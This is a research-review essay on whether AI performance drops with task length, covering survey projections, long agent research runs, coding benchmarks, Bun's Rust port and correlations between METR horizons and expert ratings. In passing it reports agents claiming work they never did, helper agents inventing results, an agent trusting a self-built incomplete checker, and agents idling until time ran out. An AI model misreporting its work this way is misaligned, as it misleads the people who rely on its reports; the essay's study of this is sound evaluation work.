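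Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030, AI will reach success rates of 88% to 97% for sufficient quality across most of the tasks in the survey. The projected range is 85% to 96% for average quality and 78% to 91% for superior quality. The April preprint had projected 80% to 95% by 2029 for sufficient quality. Near-perfect success would take longer, perhaps until 2035 for average quality. A 92% success rate would leave one in 12 or 13 answers unusable, which is too many for work where mistakes have serious consequences.

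All of these figures assume models keep improving at the same pace, although the trend comes from only six quarters. Mertens and colleagues treat the projection as an upper bound, because developers may be unable to keep increasing spending on computing power at the recent rate, and progress in algorithms and hardware may slow. They also tried a different curve, which gave similar results but relied on the same assumption. If the odds of success grew by 25% a year after August 2025 instead of 50%, the success rate on ten-hour tasks would reach only about 84% in January 2030.

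For a model released in November 2026, the equation predicts about 76% on ten-hour tasks. This should be easy to check, but no ratings of 2026 models on this survey appear to have come out yet.

### Short answers to long tasks

In one task, which a rater estimated would take a week, a training specialist has to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturing company. The programme needs selection criteria, a curriculum, mentoring, job rotations and a way to measure results, within a $150,000 budget. A person who spent a week on this would probably produce a detailed set of documents, but the model had to describe the programme in at most 700 words.

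A rater can reasonably call such a description sufficient, but producing one is a much weaker test of long work than a GDPval deliverable or a freelance project. The models also gave a single text answer rather than acting as agents. They never had to find information, open files or use software, and no early mistake could spoil hours of later work. If those steps and the risk of early mistakes make long tasks hard for AI, a survey of short answers would understate how much length matters.

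Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the survey leaves out work with files, software and repeated conversations. They reply that the word limit should have hurt the models most on long tasks, which would make the decline steeper. They add that 84% of the answers had fewer than 600 words, so the limit rarely constrained them. This is a good reply about the limit, but it doesn't address the choice of examples. The instructions required GPT-5 to write scenarios that someone could answer well in no more than three pages, which excluded long tasks that need a long product.

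This difference also helps explain why the same models did so well here and so badly on freelance work. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), the press release for the April preprint, mentions that AI was failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. The two results are consistent because a freelancer has to deliver the finished animation or floor plan. Mertens warns against treating the success rates as the share of tasks that companies can or should automate today. Murray points out in *How will AI automation hit* that the models received all the information they needed, whereas in a real workplace it may be incomplete, hard to gather or legally restricted.

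### How reliable the ratings are

The raters imagined what a manager would accept. They didn't have to use the answer, and nothing happened to them if it was wrong. METR's maintainers also faced no direct consequences, but they were judging code for projects they knew well. Six months in an occupation may be enough to judge a routine email but not an engineering plan. Participants whose work history Mertens and colleagues could verify directly answered much like the rest. This suggests that few raters invented their experience, but it can't show that the experience was sufficient.

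The study also has no human answers for comparison, so raters judged the models' work against an average worker they imagined. A score of 8 nominally means average quality, and models reached it about half the time. If raters had scored real colleagues' work on the same scale, that work might have reached an 8 much less often than they imagined. METR found something similar when maintainers rejected a third of the human patches.

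*Rising Tides*, a blog post written with the help of several chatbots, criticises the April preprint on some of these points. It argues that Prolific's participants probably guessed that AI had written the answers, because the platform advertises itself to AI developers, and that they may have changed their standards as a result. This seems likely, but it could have lowered or raised their ratings, since some people would be harsher on a chatbot and others would be impressed that it could do the task at all.

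A more serious objection in the post is that raters may have become tired or marked long tasks leniently, which would flatten the curve. A rater can check three restaurant bills in a minute, but can't tell from a quick reading whether a nine-month leadership programme would work. Mertens and colleagues randomised the order of the answers for most of the ratings, and the slope in that part of the data was −0.24, close to the overall figure. Random order protects against fatigue within a set of five answers, but not against leniency towards long tasks, because all five answers are to the same task. To test for leniency, experts would need to spend hours checking a sample of the answers to long tasks.

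The post also objects to how GPT-4 selected the tasks. GPT-4 was instructed to consider technology that might become available within the next 12 to 24 months, so the post argues that part of the dataset reflects predictions about AI. This confuses the selection of tasks with the results, because GPT-4's predictions affected which tasks entered the survey, but people rated answers from existing models. If GPT-4 was too optimistic and included tasks that were still too hard, the measured success rates would be too low. The selection does limit the conclusions, because it removed more than a third of O*NET's tasks, and a 60% success rate on the rest does not show how models would perform on those.

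#### Noise in the scores and the time estimates

Careless scoring would also flatten the curve. If a third of the raters' decisions had nothing to do with the answer, the measured slope would be about two-thirds of the true one. Almost every answer had a single rater, so the data can't show how often two raters would agree. GDPval's experts agreed only 71% of the time, even though they spent far longer on each comparison.

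The attention checks are the best evidence against this worry. If inattention flattened the curve, raters who failed one of the four checks should have a flatter curve than those who passed them all, since they were presumably less careful. The slopes were nearly the same, at −0.272 and −0.267. Simple inattention therefore doesn't seem to be the cause, although careful raters can still disagree.

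Errors in the estimated task lengths are harder to dismiss. The post describes some of the estimates as doubtful, including the full week for the leadership programme. If raters misjudge lengths, some short tasks are counted as long and some long tasks as short, which shrinks the measured difference in success between them. Most raters estimated the length after reading the answers, which might have influenced them, but the slope hardly changes when the analysis uses estimates made beforehand.

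Mertens and colleagues also ran a simulation to see how large random errors in the task lengths would have to be to flatten a slope of −1.08 to the −0.27 they found, which is a quarter as steep. The typical error had to reach a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible.

The simulation probably understates the effect of errors in the raters' estimates, because it treats those estimates as the true lengths and adds errors to them. The estimates already contain errors, so the true lengths must vary less than the estimates do, and a smaller error is enough to blur the differences between them. A rough calculation that allows for this puts the necessary error at a factor of about 2.5. METR thinks one in five of its own estimates is off by more than a factor of four, which implies a typical error of about a factor of two. If the MIT raters were equally accurate, the true slope would be around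 −0.5, and success would fall by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in length, compared with 7 points in the published curve.

#### What a two-thirds success rate can hide

Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, reports that the most capable models in the study produced usable work about two-thirds of the time. Thompson, who directs the group and co-wrote the study, notes that such a model might do two-thirds of the tasks well every time and the rest badly, or it might succeed at each task only some of the time.

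The distinction matters to employers. In the first case, a company could find out which tasks the model handles well and stop checking those. In the second, someone would have to review every answer, which could take hours for a week-long task. The survey can't separate the two cases because raters saw only one answer from each model to each example. Collecting several answers from each model to each example would show which case is closer to the truth.

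## Long agent runs on research papers and codebases

Each model in the MIT study gave one short answer, even to tasks that would take a person a week. Agents can work for hours or days. How long an agent runs is separate from how long the task would take a person, so the link between run length and quality needs its own evidence. Extra time helps if the agent uses it to find and fix its mistakes, but it may do harm if later steps build on them.

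### Six days on an unpublished research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents could not look up the answers or remember them from training. One question was how to describe and control the personas of language models. The other was how to detect when the data going into a model for tables has changed in character.

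Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw, with $3,000 of model usage, GPUs for experiments and full internet access. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

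The reviewers still clearly rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the tables paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They objected to hand-picked or artificial data, dense writing and conclusions that went far beyond the evidence. The agent working on tables, for example, tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

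The agents used their time badly. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. On tables, it discarded six approaches within 14 hours and never changed course again. Both runs left more than half of the model budget unspent. Neither paper met the agent's own standard by the original deadline, so Kirgis and colleagues allowed another 24 hours. One agent spent nine hours of this testing a new method, which failed. The other ended with one more "weak reject" from its own AI reviewer, so an extra day evidently doesn't help much when the agent stays on the same course.

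In a repeat of the tables question, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, went wrong in a different way. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and had almost nothing left for large experiments or writing. It found a dataset with a real change in the data, whereas Opus had mostly used artificial changes, but its experiments were also too small and it contributed nothing new.

Two rejections are very little evidence about agents in general. Even if agents could write an acceptable paper on 78% of such questions, they would fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. The low scores are more informative than the count, since neither paper was borderline. But the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the evaluation. No other researchers tried the same questions in six days, so it is also unclear how people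 would have done under these conditions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help.

### Fifteen follow-up papers by nine agents

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested more agents on more questions, but mostly used an AI model to grade the work. Ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, helped choose 15 of their own papers and proposed an unpublished follow-up to each. One follow-up was to determine how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output becomes useless. Nine agents received the original papers with their code and data, and each wrote all 15 follow-ups. The agents had no time limit, and whenever one stopped, the researchers restarted it, up to five times, until it judged its own work complete. The 135 runs averaged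 about 14 hours each.

Each scientist said what a follow-up would have to achieve. Claude Opus 5 turned these conditions into a task description and a rubric, and the scientists corrected both, making 112 edits in total. The rubric has two parts. The integrity items cover whether the work is honest, for instance whether the numbers in the paper match the logs. The direction items cover whether all the required files are there and the results meet the scientist's targets. The task description includes all these conditions, so the agents knew what the grader would check.

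GPT-6 Astra graded every submission four times, and an item counted as passed only if at least three of the four gradings agreed. To check the grader, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to criticise anonymous papers by three of the agents. The grader agreed with all 41 criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal. It agreed with about 80% of those about major weaknesses and 69% of those about scientific quality, counting only criticisms that the rubric covered. The comparison used only faults that experts had found, so it can't show how often the grader objects to good work.

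These results are for six of the nine agents:

| Agent | Integrity items passed | Direction items passed | Papers with no integrity fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 of 15 |

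GPT-6 Astra's first place deserves some caution because the same model did the grading, and the scientists' check included none of its papers.

None of the 135 submissions met every condition. This is a strict standard, since an agent with an 84% chance of passing each of 20 independent items would pass them all only 3% of the time. In 128 submissions, required files or records, such as a plan written before the experiments, were missing or inadequate. But 83 submissions also missed the scientific targets, so most would have failed even with better records. GPT-6 Astra came closest, meeting at least 90% of the scientist's success conditions on four of its 15 papers.

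The two studies differ sharply in how honest they found the agents to be. Lee and colleagues found integrity faults in 114 submissions, including 68 in which the agent claimed work it had never done. Claude Opus 4.8 produced nine of those. Kirgis and colleagues used the same model in the NeurIPS experiments and found no sign that the final papers hid or misrepresented results. Lee and colleagues' rubric is broader, because it also counts inconsistencies between a paper and its code. The scaffold may matter too, since the main agent in the NeurIPS experiments was told to check its helpers' work and caught five cases in which they had invented or misreported results.

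#### Did longer runs score higher?

Lee and colleagues compared pairs of runs to see whether the longer one passed more of the rubric. Their measure, Somers' D, is the share of pairs in which the longer run scored higher minus the share in which it scored lower. It is 1 if the longer run always scores higher, −1 if it always scores lower, and 0 if there is no relationship. The brackets give 95% intervals:

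| Comparison | Integrity items | Direction items |
|---|---|---|
| Hours, same agent on different papers | −0.02 (−0.20 to 0.18) | −0.06 (−0.26 to 0.14) |
| Steps, same agent on different papers | 0.02 (−0.15 to 0.18) | 0.01 (−0.17 to 0.19) |
| Hours, different agents on the same paper | −0.31 (−0.45 to −0.17) | −0.32 (−0.45 to −0.19) |

For a given agent, neither hours nor steps were meaningfully associated with the score. If there are no ties, a D of −0.06 means the longer run scored higher in 47% of pairs and lower in 53%. The top of the interval, 0.14, would correspond to 57% and 43%, so the data can't rule out a modest benefit from longer runs.

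The values in the last row are negative because the slower agents were weaker overall, not because working longer made papers worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, typically worked for 19.5 hours and passed 52% of the direction items, while GPT-5.6 Sol typically worked for 2.9 hours and passed 75%.

Comparing one agent's runs avoids this problem but introduces another, because each run was on a different paper. Harder papers probably take longer and get lower scores, which could hide a benefit from extra work. A better test would give the same agent the same task with different amounts of time.

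In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told agents how long to work on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, with the longest request usually 16 times the shortest. GPT-6 Astra followed these instructions fairly well, working about 12 times longer on the longest requests than on the shortest. Its score rose on 23% of tasks and stayed the same on 64%, so it must have fallen on about 13%. Each request was run only once, so some of the rises and falls are presumably due to chance. The net benefit is therefore closer to 10% of tasks than to 23%.

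These scores come from each benchmark's own grader, not from experts. About a quarter of the tasks are exam-style questions on which an extra hour of work may be pointless, and tasks that already have full marks can't improve. Extra time can still matter on a particular task. On one computer-use task, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

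Agents also don't always work for the whole of a long run. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then put itself to sleep until the time was up.

#### Mistakes that survive a long run

Agents often had the time to fix a problem but didn't recognise it or act on it. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that in 58 the agent had accepted a limited check as proof that its work was complete. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but omitted four from the program that launched them. It then built a checking tool from the same incomplete list. The tool reported 41 of 41 experiments finished, and the agent trusted this in its later reviews.

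Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced mistakes through 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original mistake typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something the agents had seen or written contradicted the mistake before the final failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. In a longer run, agents have more chances to notice such evidence, but a false belief also has more time to spread.

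Wang and colleagues used Claude to label the runs, and its judgments about where a mistake began are uncertain. In 37 of the 88 runs that also had human labels, Claude placed the mistake earlier than the step that people had marked as decisive. The study also covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often successful agents recover from an early mistake.

### Programs that agents extend again and again

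In software, a poor early decision can stay in the code for years. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents cope with their own earlier decisions. Each of its 36 problems starts with a small program and then adds requirements in three to eight stages. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files, and later stages add other programming languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic corrections. An agent that wrote the first version only for Python then has to rework it or add special cases.

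At each stage the agent receives its existing code and the new requirements, but not its earlier conversation or the tests. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, passed every test at 14.8% of the 196 stages. Excluding tests carried over from earlier stages raises this to 28.1%, so about half of the stages where the new features worked failed because something older was broken. No agent got through all the stages of any problem.

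Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. Their "erosion" score shows how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already very complex. They first give each function a mass:

mass = C × √L

Here C is the number of independent paths through the function, which grows with every branch or loop, and L is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a C above 10. Suppose a program has one function with 12 paths and 64 lines, and four functions with 3 paths and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 12 × √64, or 96, and each small one has a mass of 3 × √16, or 12. Erosion is then 96 / 144, or 67%. A second score, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known patterns of wasteful code.

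| Measure | Agents | 473 human-led projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 68% | 34% |
| Average verbosity | 44% | 19% |
| Cases in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 2.6 points | 0.5 points |

In one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pieces of code instead of one helper function.

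The last row of the table is only a rough comparison, because a step for an agent is a whole new set of requirements, while a step in a human project is the gap between two sampled changes. The agents also started from nothing, whereas the human projects are mostly established codebases. No agent attempted the later stages from a clean human-written version, so harder requirements may explain part of the decline in test results.

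Instructing GPT-5.5 to avoid wordy and overcomplicated code reduced its average erosion from 49% to 21%, below the human average. However, the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, and the code generally still got worse from stage to stage.

No maintainer read this code, so the study doesn't show when it would have become unacceptable. Splitting a large function into small pieces lowers measured erosion even if the pieces are badly designed. In the earlier experiment on agents building on each other's patches, standard complexity measures did little to explain why agents' code was harder to extend. The rise in erosion may indicate that the code was becoming harder to maintain, but it is weaker evidence than a reviewer's rejection.

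### Bun's move to Rust in 11 days

The most impressive recent example of long agent work is probably the port of Bun, a popular set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026), Bun's creator, describes moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors that Zig allows. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the project had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and Sumner estimated that a small team would need a year to rewrite it. With a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, the rewrite took 11 days.

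Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account isn't independent, but people outside the company can check some of it. Sumner reports that Claude Code has used the Rust version since June and that "barely anyone noticed". In July, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found a Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code that was newer than any normal public release. This supports the claim that the new code was in everyday use.

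Unlike the research agents and those in SlopCodeBench, the Bun agents had existing tests to check their work against. The tests were written in TypeScript and checked what the program does, so they also worked on the Rust version, as Willison explains in an earlier post. When the agents broke something the tests covered, they could find out and try again. They also had a finished design to copy, which spared them most of the decisions that went wrong in SlopCodeBench.

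The port amounts to a year of work for a team, but much of it consisted of translating one file at a time, which many agents could do in parallel. It therefore isn't a year-long task in METR's sense, either. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that Sumner tried the method on three files before scaling it up to 64 agents.

Outside reviews are mostly blog posts and bug reports, and they focus on problems the tests couldn't detect. *slopcoding at 90k github stars* counts over 13,000 "unsafe" blocks, sections in which Rust relaxes some of its memory protections. That is about twice the density in Deno, a similar program also written in Rust. Within a day of the merge on 14 May, a user reported that a basic function could read memory the program had already released. The agents had caused this by copying a pattern that is safe in Zig but not in Rust. *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* criticises the port as a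 line-by-line translation that doesn't follow normal Rust style.

Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI generated a week after the merge, counts 13,365 unsafe places and classifies most of those inherited from Zig as replaceable. This supports the critics, although the company's own audit can't settle how serious the problem is. Some unsafe code is unavoidable in a program that calls libraries written in other languages. No outside experts appear to have reviewed the whole port systematically, so there is no acceptance rate to compare with the test results. The port preserved Bun's behaviour well enough for daily use, but at the merge it lacked much of the memory safety that was a main reason for choosing Rust.

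Sumner supervised the 11 days of work. He spent three hours planning with Claude before any coding, then most of the period reading the agents' output and having Claude change the process when he found problems.

Other successful agent work also depends on this kind of help. According to OpenAI's own data, reported by Help Net Security in September 2026, people intervened in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the company's agents completed successfully. In October, OpenAI put its success rate on tasks of that length at 35%. If people still intervened in over half of the successful tasks, the agents completed fewer than 18% of all tasks of that length alone. An intervention might be a one-line answer or a major correction, so the share of tasks with interventions doesn't measure how much people contributed to the final quality.

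## The same models compared on task length and expert ratings

Models with longer time horizons generally get better ratings from experts. But newer models also do better on almost every other test, and a model's release date predicts its ratings about as well as its horizon does.

### Models with both kinds of score

The table lists 14 models that have a METR horizon and at least one human-graded score. Horizons are in minutes. TH1 is METR's original task collection, which it ran on its own software, Vivaria. TH1.1 is the January 2026 collection, which it ran on Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute. The last column gives the horizons METR calculated from maintainers' decisions on SWE-bench patches.

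| Model | Released | TH1 (Vivaria) | TH1.1 (Inspect) | GDPval, wins or ties | Remote Labor Index | Under maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 | 5 | 12.5% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 19–30 | 11–20 | – | – | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 56 | 60 | – | – | 6 |
| o4-mini | Apr 2025 | 79 | – | 29.1% | – | – |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 94 | 121 | 35.2% | – | – |
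| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | – | – | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jun 2025 | 40 | – | – | 0.83% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 2025 | 114 | 101 | 47.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 138 | 214 | 38.8% | 1.67% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | 122 | – | – | 2.08% | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | – | 237 | about 54% | 1.25% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 289 | 320 | about 60% | 3.75% | – |
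| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | – | 394 | 70.9% | 2.50% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | – | 719 | – | 4.17% | – |

Most of the horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR measured two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so that row has ranges. Only the Opus 4.6 figure includes METR's March 2026 correction. Correcting the others could change the order of models with similar horizons, but not much else.

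The GDPval scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*. GPT-5 won 35.5% of its comparisons outright and won or tied 38.8%, so its launch score of 39% must include ties. For Claude Opus 4.5, the blog post *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* mentions a 12-point jump over Opus 4.1, which implies a score of about 60%. Press reports on GPT-5.2's release gave the same figure and put Gemini 3 Pro at about 54%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were also tested on GDPval, but Patwardhan and colleagues show these models' overall scores only in a chart.

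Each row combines results from somewhat different agents. On TH1, METR ran most models in its own modular-public scaffold, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. On GDPval, Opus 4.1 ran in Anthropic's own app. For the Remote Labor Index (RLI), Scale Labs tested agents in a command-line scaffold called OpenHands and in a computer-use scaffold, and reports each agent's better result. Opus 4.6 ran in CoWork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The amount of reasoning also varies. METR ran GPT-5.2 on its "high" setting, and OpenAI used "heavy" for GDPval. On RLI, the model scored 2.50% on "medium" and 2.08% on the default setting.

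The table ends in February 2026 because later models lack one score or the other. GPT-5.5, for example, has an RLI score, but METR lists it among the models without a horizon.

### How closely the rankings agree

Spearman's rank correlation measures whether two scores put models in the same order:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The calculations below use a model's TH1.1 horizon if it has one and its TH1 horizon otherwise.

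Seven models have both a horizon and an RLI score. Rank 1 is the lowest:

| Model | Rank by horizon | Rank by automation rate | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The squared rank differences add up to 10, so ρ is 1 − 60/336, or 0.82. For the eight models with GDPval scores, the sum is 6 and ρ is 1 − 36/504, or 0.93. For the five models that maintainers judged, the correlation is only 0.10 after adjusting for the tie between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

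These numbers are very uncertain. A rough 95% interval for the RLI correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.97, without accounting for noise in the scores. The seven models completed between two and ten projects each, so one more success can move a model up a rank or two. RLI also has an Elo score, a chess-style rating based on reviewers' direct comparisons of two agents' deliverables. This would be a better measure here because it can distinguish between agents that both fail. Scale Labs reports that newer models consistently rank higher on it, even though nearly all the deliverables failed when the leaderboard launched.

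The correlation is low when maintainers judge the work, almost entirely because of GPT-5. Among the other four models, all from Anthropic, it is 0.8. With only five models, a small change in one horizon can also change the correlation a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes when METR ran the TH1 tasks on Inspect instead of Vivaria. If Sonnet 4.5 ranked above GPT-5 by horizon, the correlation across all five models would be 0.46.

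A rank correlation also ignores how much the ratings improve. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the horizon more than doubled, but the number of successful RLI projects rose only from nine to ten. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, the horizon grew by a factor of 1.8 and the GDPval score rose by 32 points. More than half of that rise came from ties, which went from 3% of comparisons to 21%, while outright wins rose by 14 points. OpenAI also notes that GPT-5.2 has tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked, which may explain some of the improvement. A longer horizon doesn't predict, even roughly, how much expert ratings will rise.

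### Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro

Claude Opus 4.1 beat GPT-5 on GDPval by nearly nine points, although GPT-5 had the longer time horizon. The size of GPT-5's lead in horizon depends on the version of METR's tasks. On TH1 the two models were nearly tied, at 138 minutes for GPT-5 (95% interval 68 to 281) and 114 minutes for Opus 4.1 (56 to 215). On TH1.1, GPT-5's horizon was about twice as long as Opus 4.1's.

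The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that METR's intervals are too wide to separate even models of obviously different ability, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is a fair warning about small differences, but overlapping intervals make models seem harder to separate than they are. The intervals' width comes mostly from the choice of tasks, and all the models attempt largely the same ones. An unusually easy set of tasks would lengthen the horizons of both models in a comparison, so their order is more certain than either horizon.

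Claude Opus 4.1's advantage in appearance probably explains much of its lead on GDPval. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory on real-world knowledge* (2025) reports that Claude's win rate was 46% for PDFs, 45% for Excel files and 48% for PowerPoint presentations, but only 14% for plain text, which has the least formatting. GPT-5, the model with the longer horizon, reached 22% on plain text. Plain-text tasks come from different occupations, so formatting may not explain all of this difference. Most of METR's tasks have no slides or page layouts to judge, so better presentation would hardly affect a model's horizon. OpenAI raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 points, more than half of its deficit to Claude, just by prompting it to check its formatting.

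The weak code quality that counted against GPT-5 in the maintainers' reviews wouldn't shorten its horizon either, because automated grading doesn't measure readability. A company that trains its models mainly to pass tests could therefore lengthen their horizons without improving the code quality that reviewers assess.

Gemini 3 Pro fits the pattern on GDPval, where it ranks between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, as it does by horizon. On RLI it completed three projects, one fewer than GPT-5, despite being newer and having a slightly longer horizon. A difference of one project isn't evidence that it is worse than GPT-5. But it also completed six fewer than Opus 4.5, which came out in the same month, and that is a larger gap than one would expect from their horizons of four and five hours.

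### Newer models are better at nearly everything

A correlation between horizons and ratings would appear even if the two had nothing to do with each other, as long as both improved over time. GPT-5.2's launch page shows how broad the improvement can be. It reports higher scores than GPT-5.1's on every capability test with results for both, from graduate-level science questions to customer support for a phone company. Across a series of such models, science scores would correlate strongly with customer-support scores, but nobody would conclude that knowing more physics makes a model better at handling phone contracts. (A launch page is also a place where a company picks favourable tests, and OpenAI allowed GPT-5.2 more reasoning.)

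Ranking the same models by month of release shows how little the horizon adds:

| Expert rating | Models | Correlation with horizon | Correlation with release month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 8 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Remote Labor Index | 7 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Maintainers | 5 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The models' release dates predict the experts' ranking about as well as METR's time horizons do. The partial correlation between time horizon and the experts' ranking, controlling for release month, is about 0.2 for GDPval and 0.4 for RLI. But the 95% intervals run from below −0.6 to above 0.8, so these estimates are too imprecise to show whether time horizon predicts anything that release date doesn't.

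Comparing models of about the same age avoids the problem of release date more directly. Counting each benchmark separately, the table of models allows ten comparisons between models released in the same month or in neighbouring months. The model with the longer horizon got the better rating in six of them, and chance alone would average five. The six were four of the five comparisons on GDPval and two of the four on RLI. The model with the longer horizon did not get the better rating in the only comparison using maintainers' ratings.

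In all four cases where the model with the longer horizon did worse, an Anthropic model beat an OpenAI model. The winners were Opus 4.1 on GDPval, Opus 4.5 on RLI, and Sonnet 4.5 both on RLI and when maintainers judged the work. Anthropic's models may produce work that people like better than you would expect from their horizons, or they may have run in better scaffolds. The exception to Anthropic's advantage is GDPval in December 2025, where GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.5 by about 11 points in grading that OpenAI organised itself. With so few models, the pattern could also be a coincidence. Two of the four cases also depend on Sonnet 4.5 having a shorter horizon than GPT-5, which is uncertain.

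#### Removing general capability

A model's release date is only a stand-in for its general capability, which Epoch AI tries to measure directly with its Capabilities Index, a single number that combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the index began rising faster in April 2024 and METR's horizons in October 2024. It notes that the change roughly coincides with the first reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. If the same change in training raised scores in general, horizons and expert ratings would rise together without either causing the other.

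According to Aigazine's *Epoch data shows Gemini 3 Pro leads with 4.9-hour time horizon*, a second-hand report, the index accounts for 92% of the variation in METR's horizons. That sounds as if the horizon contains almost no separate information. But the models behind such a figure range from very weak to very strong, and an index can fit a wide range well while getting the order of close competitors wrong. Epoch AI used it to predict the horizons of three leading models:

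| Model | Predicted from the index | METR's TH1.1 horizon | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 hours | 4.0 hours | about 54% | 1.25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 hours | 6.6 hours | 70.9% | 2.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 hours | 5.3 hours | about 60% | 3.75% |

Of the three models, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on the index but had the shortest horizon in METR's measurements and the lowest expert ratings on both benchmarks. The GDPval ranking matches the order of METR's measured horizons. This is the best sign in the data that a model's horizon helps predict expert ratings beyond what its general capability predicts. The reason may be that METR's tasks and professional projects both require many steps with tools, while the index includes many short questions. With only three models, however, two random orders would match one time in six.

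Models with similar general capability can also get very different expert ratings. Epoch AI's capability index is 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, each well within the other's margin of error. On RLI, however, Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects and GPT-5.5 completed 6.25%. RLI tested GPT-5.5 rather than the Pro version, and Fable 5 had a larger budget, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

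#### What the horizon itself measures

The essay *How to game the METR plot* suggests that a horizon might add little to a model's plain accuracy on METR's tasks. For ranking models, this is nearly true, and the mathematics shows why. Suppose all models share the same slope, β, and attempt the same tasks. The best-fitting horizon, h, is then the one that satisfies

Σ wS = Σ wp

where the sums run over all tasks, S is the model's actual success rate on a task, p is the rate the curve predicts, and w is the weight METR gives the task. The left side is the model's weighted total score. The right side rises steadily with h, so each total score corresponds to exactly one horizon. Two models with the same total get the same horizon, even if one passed more long tasks and the other more short ones.

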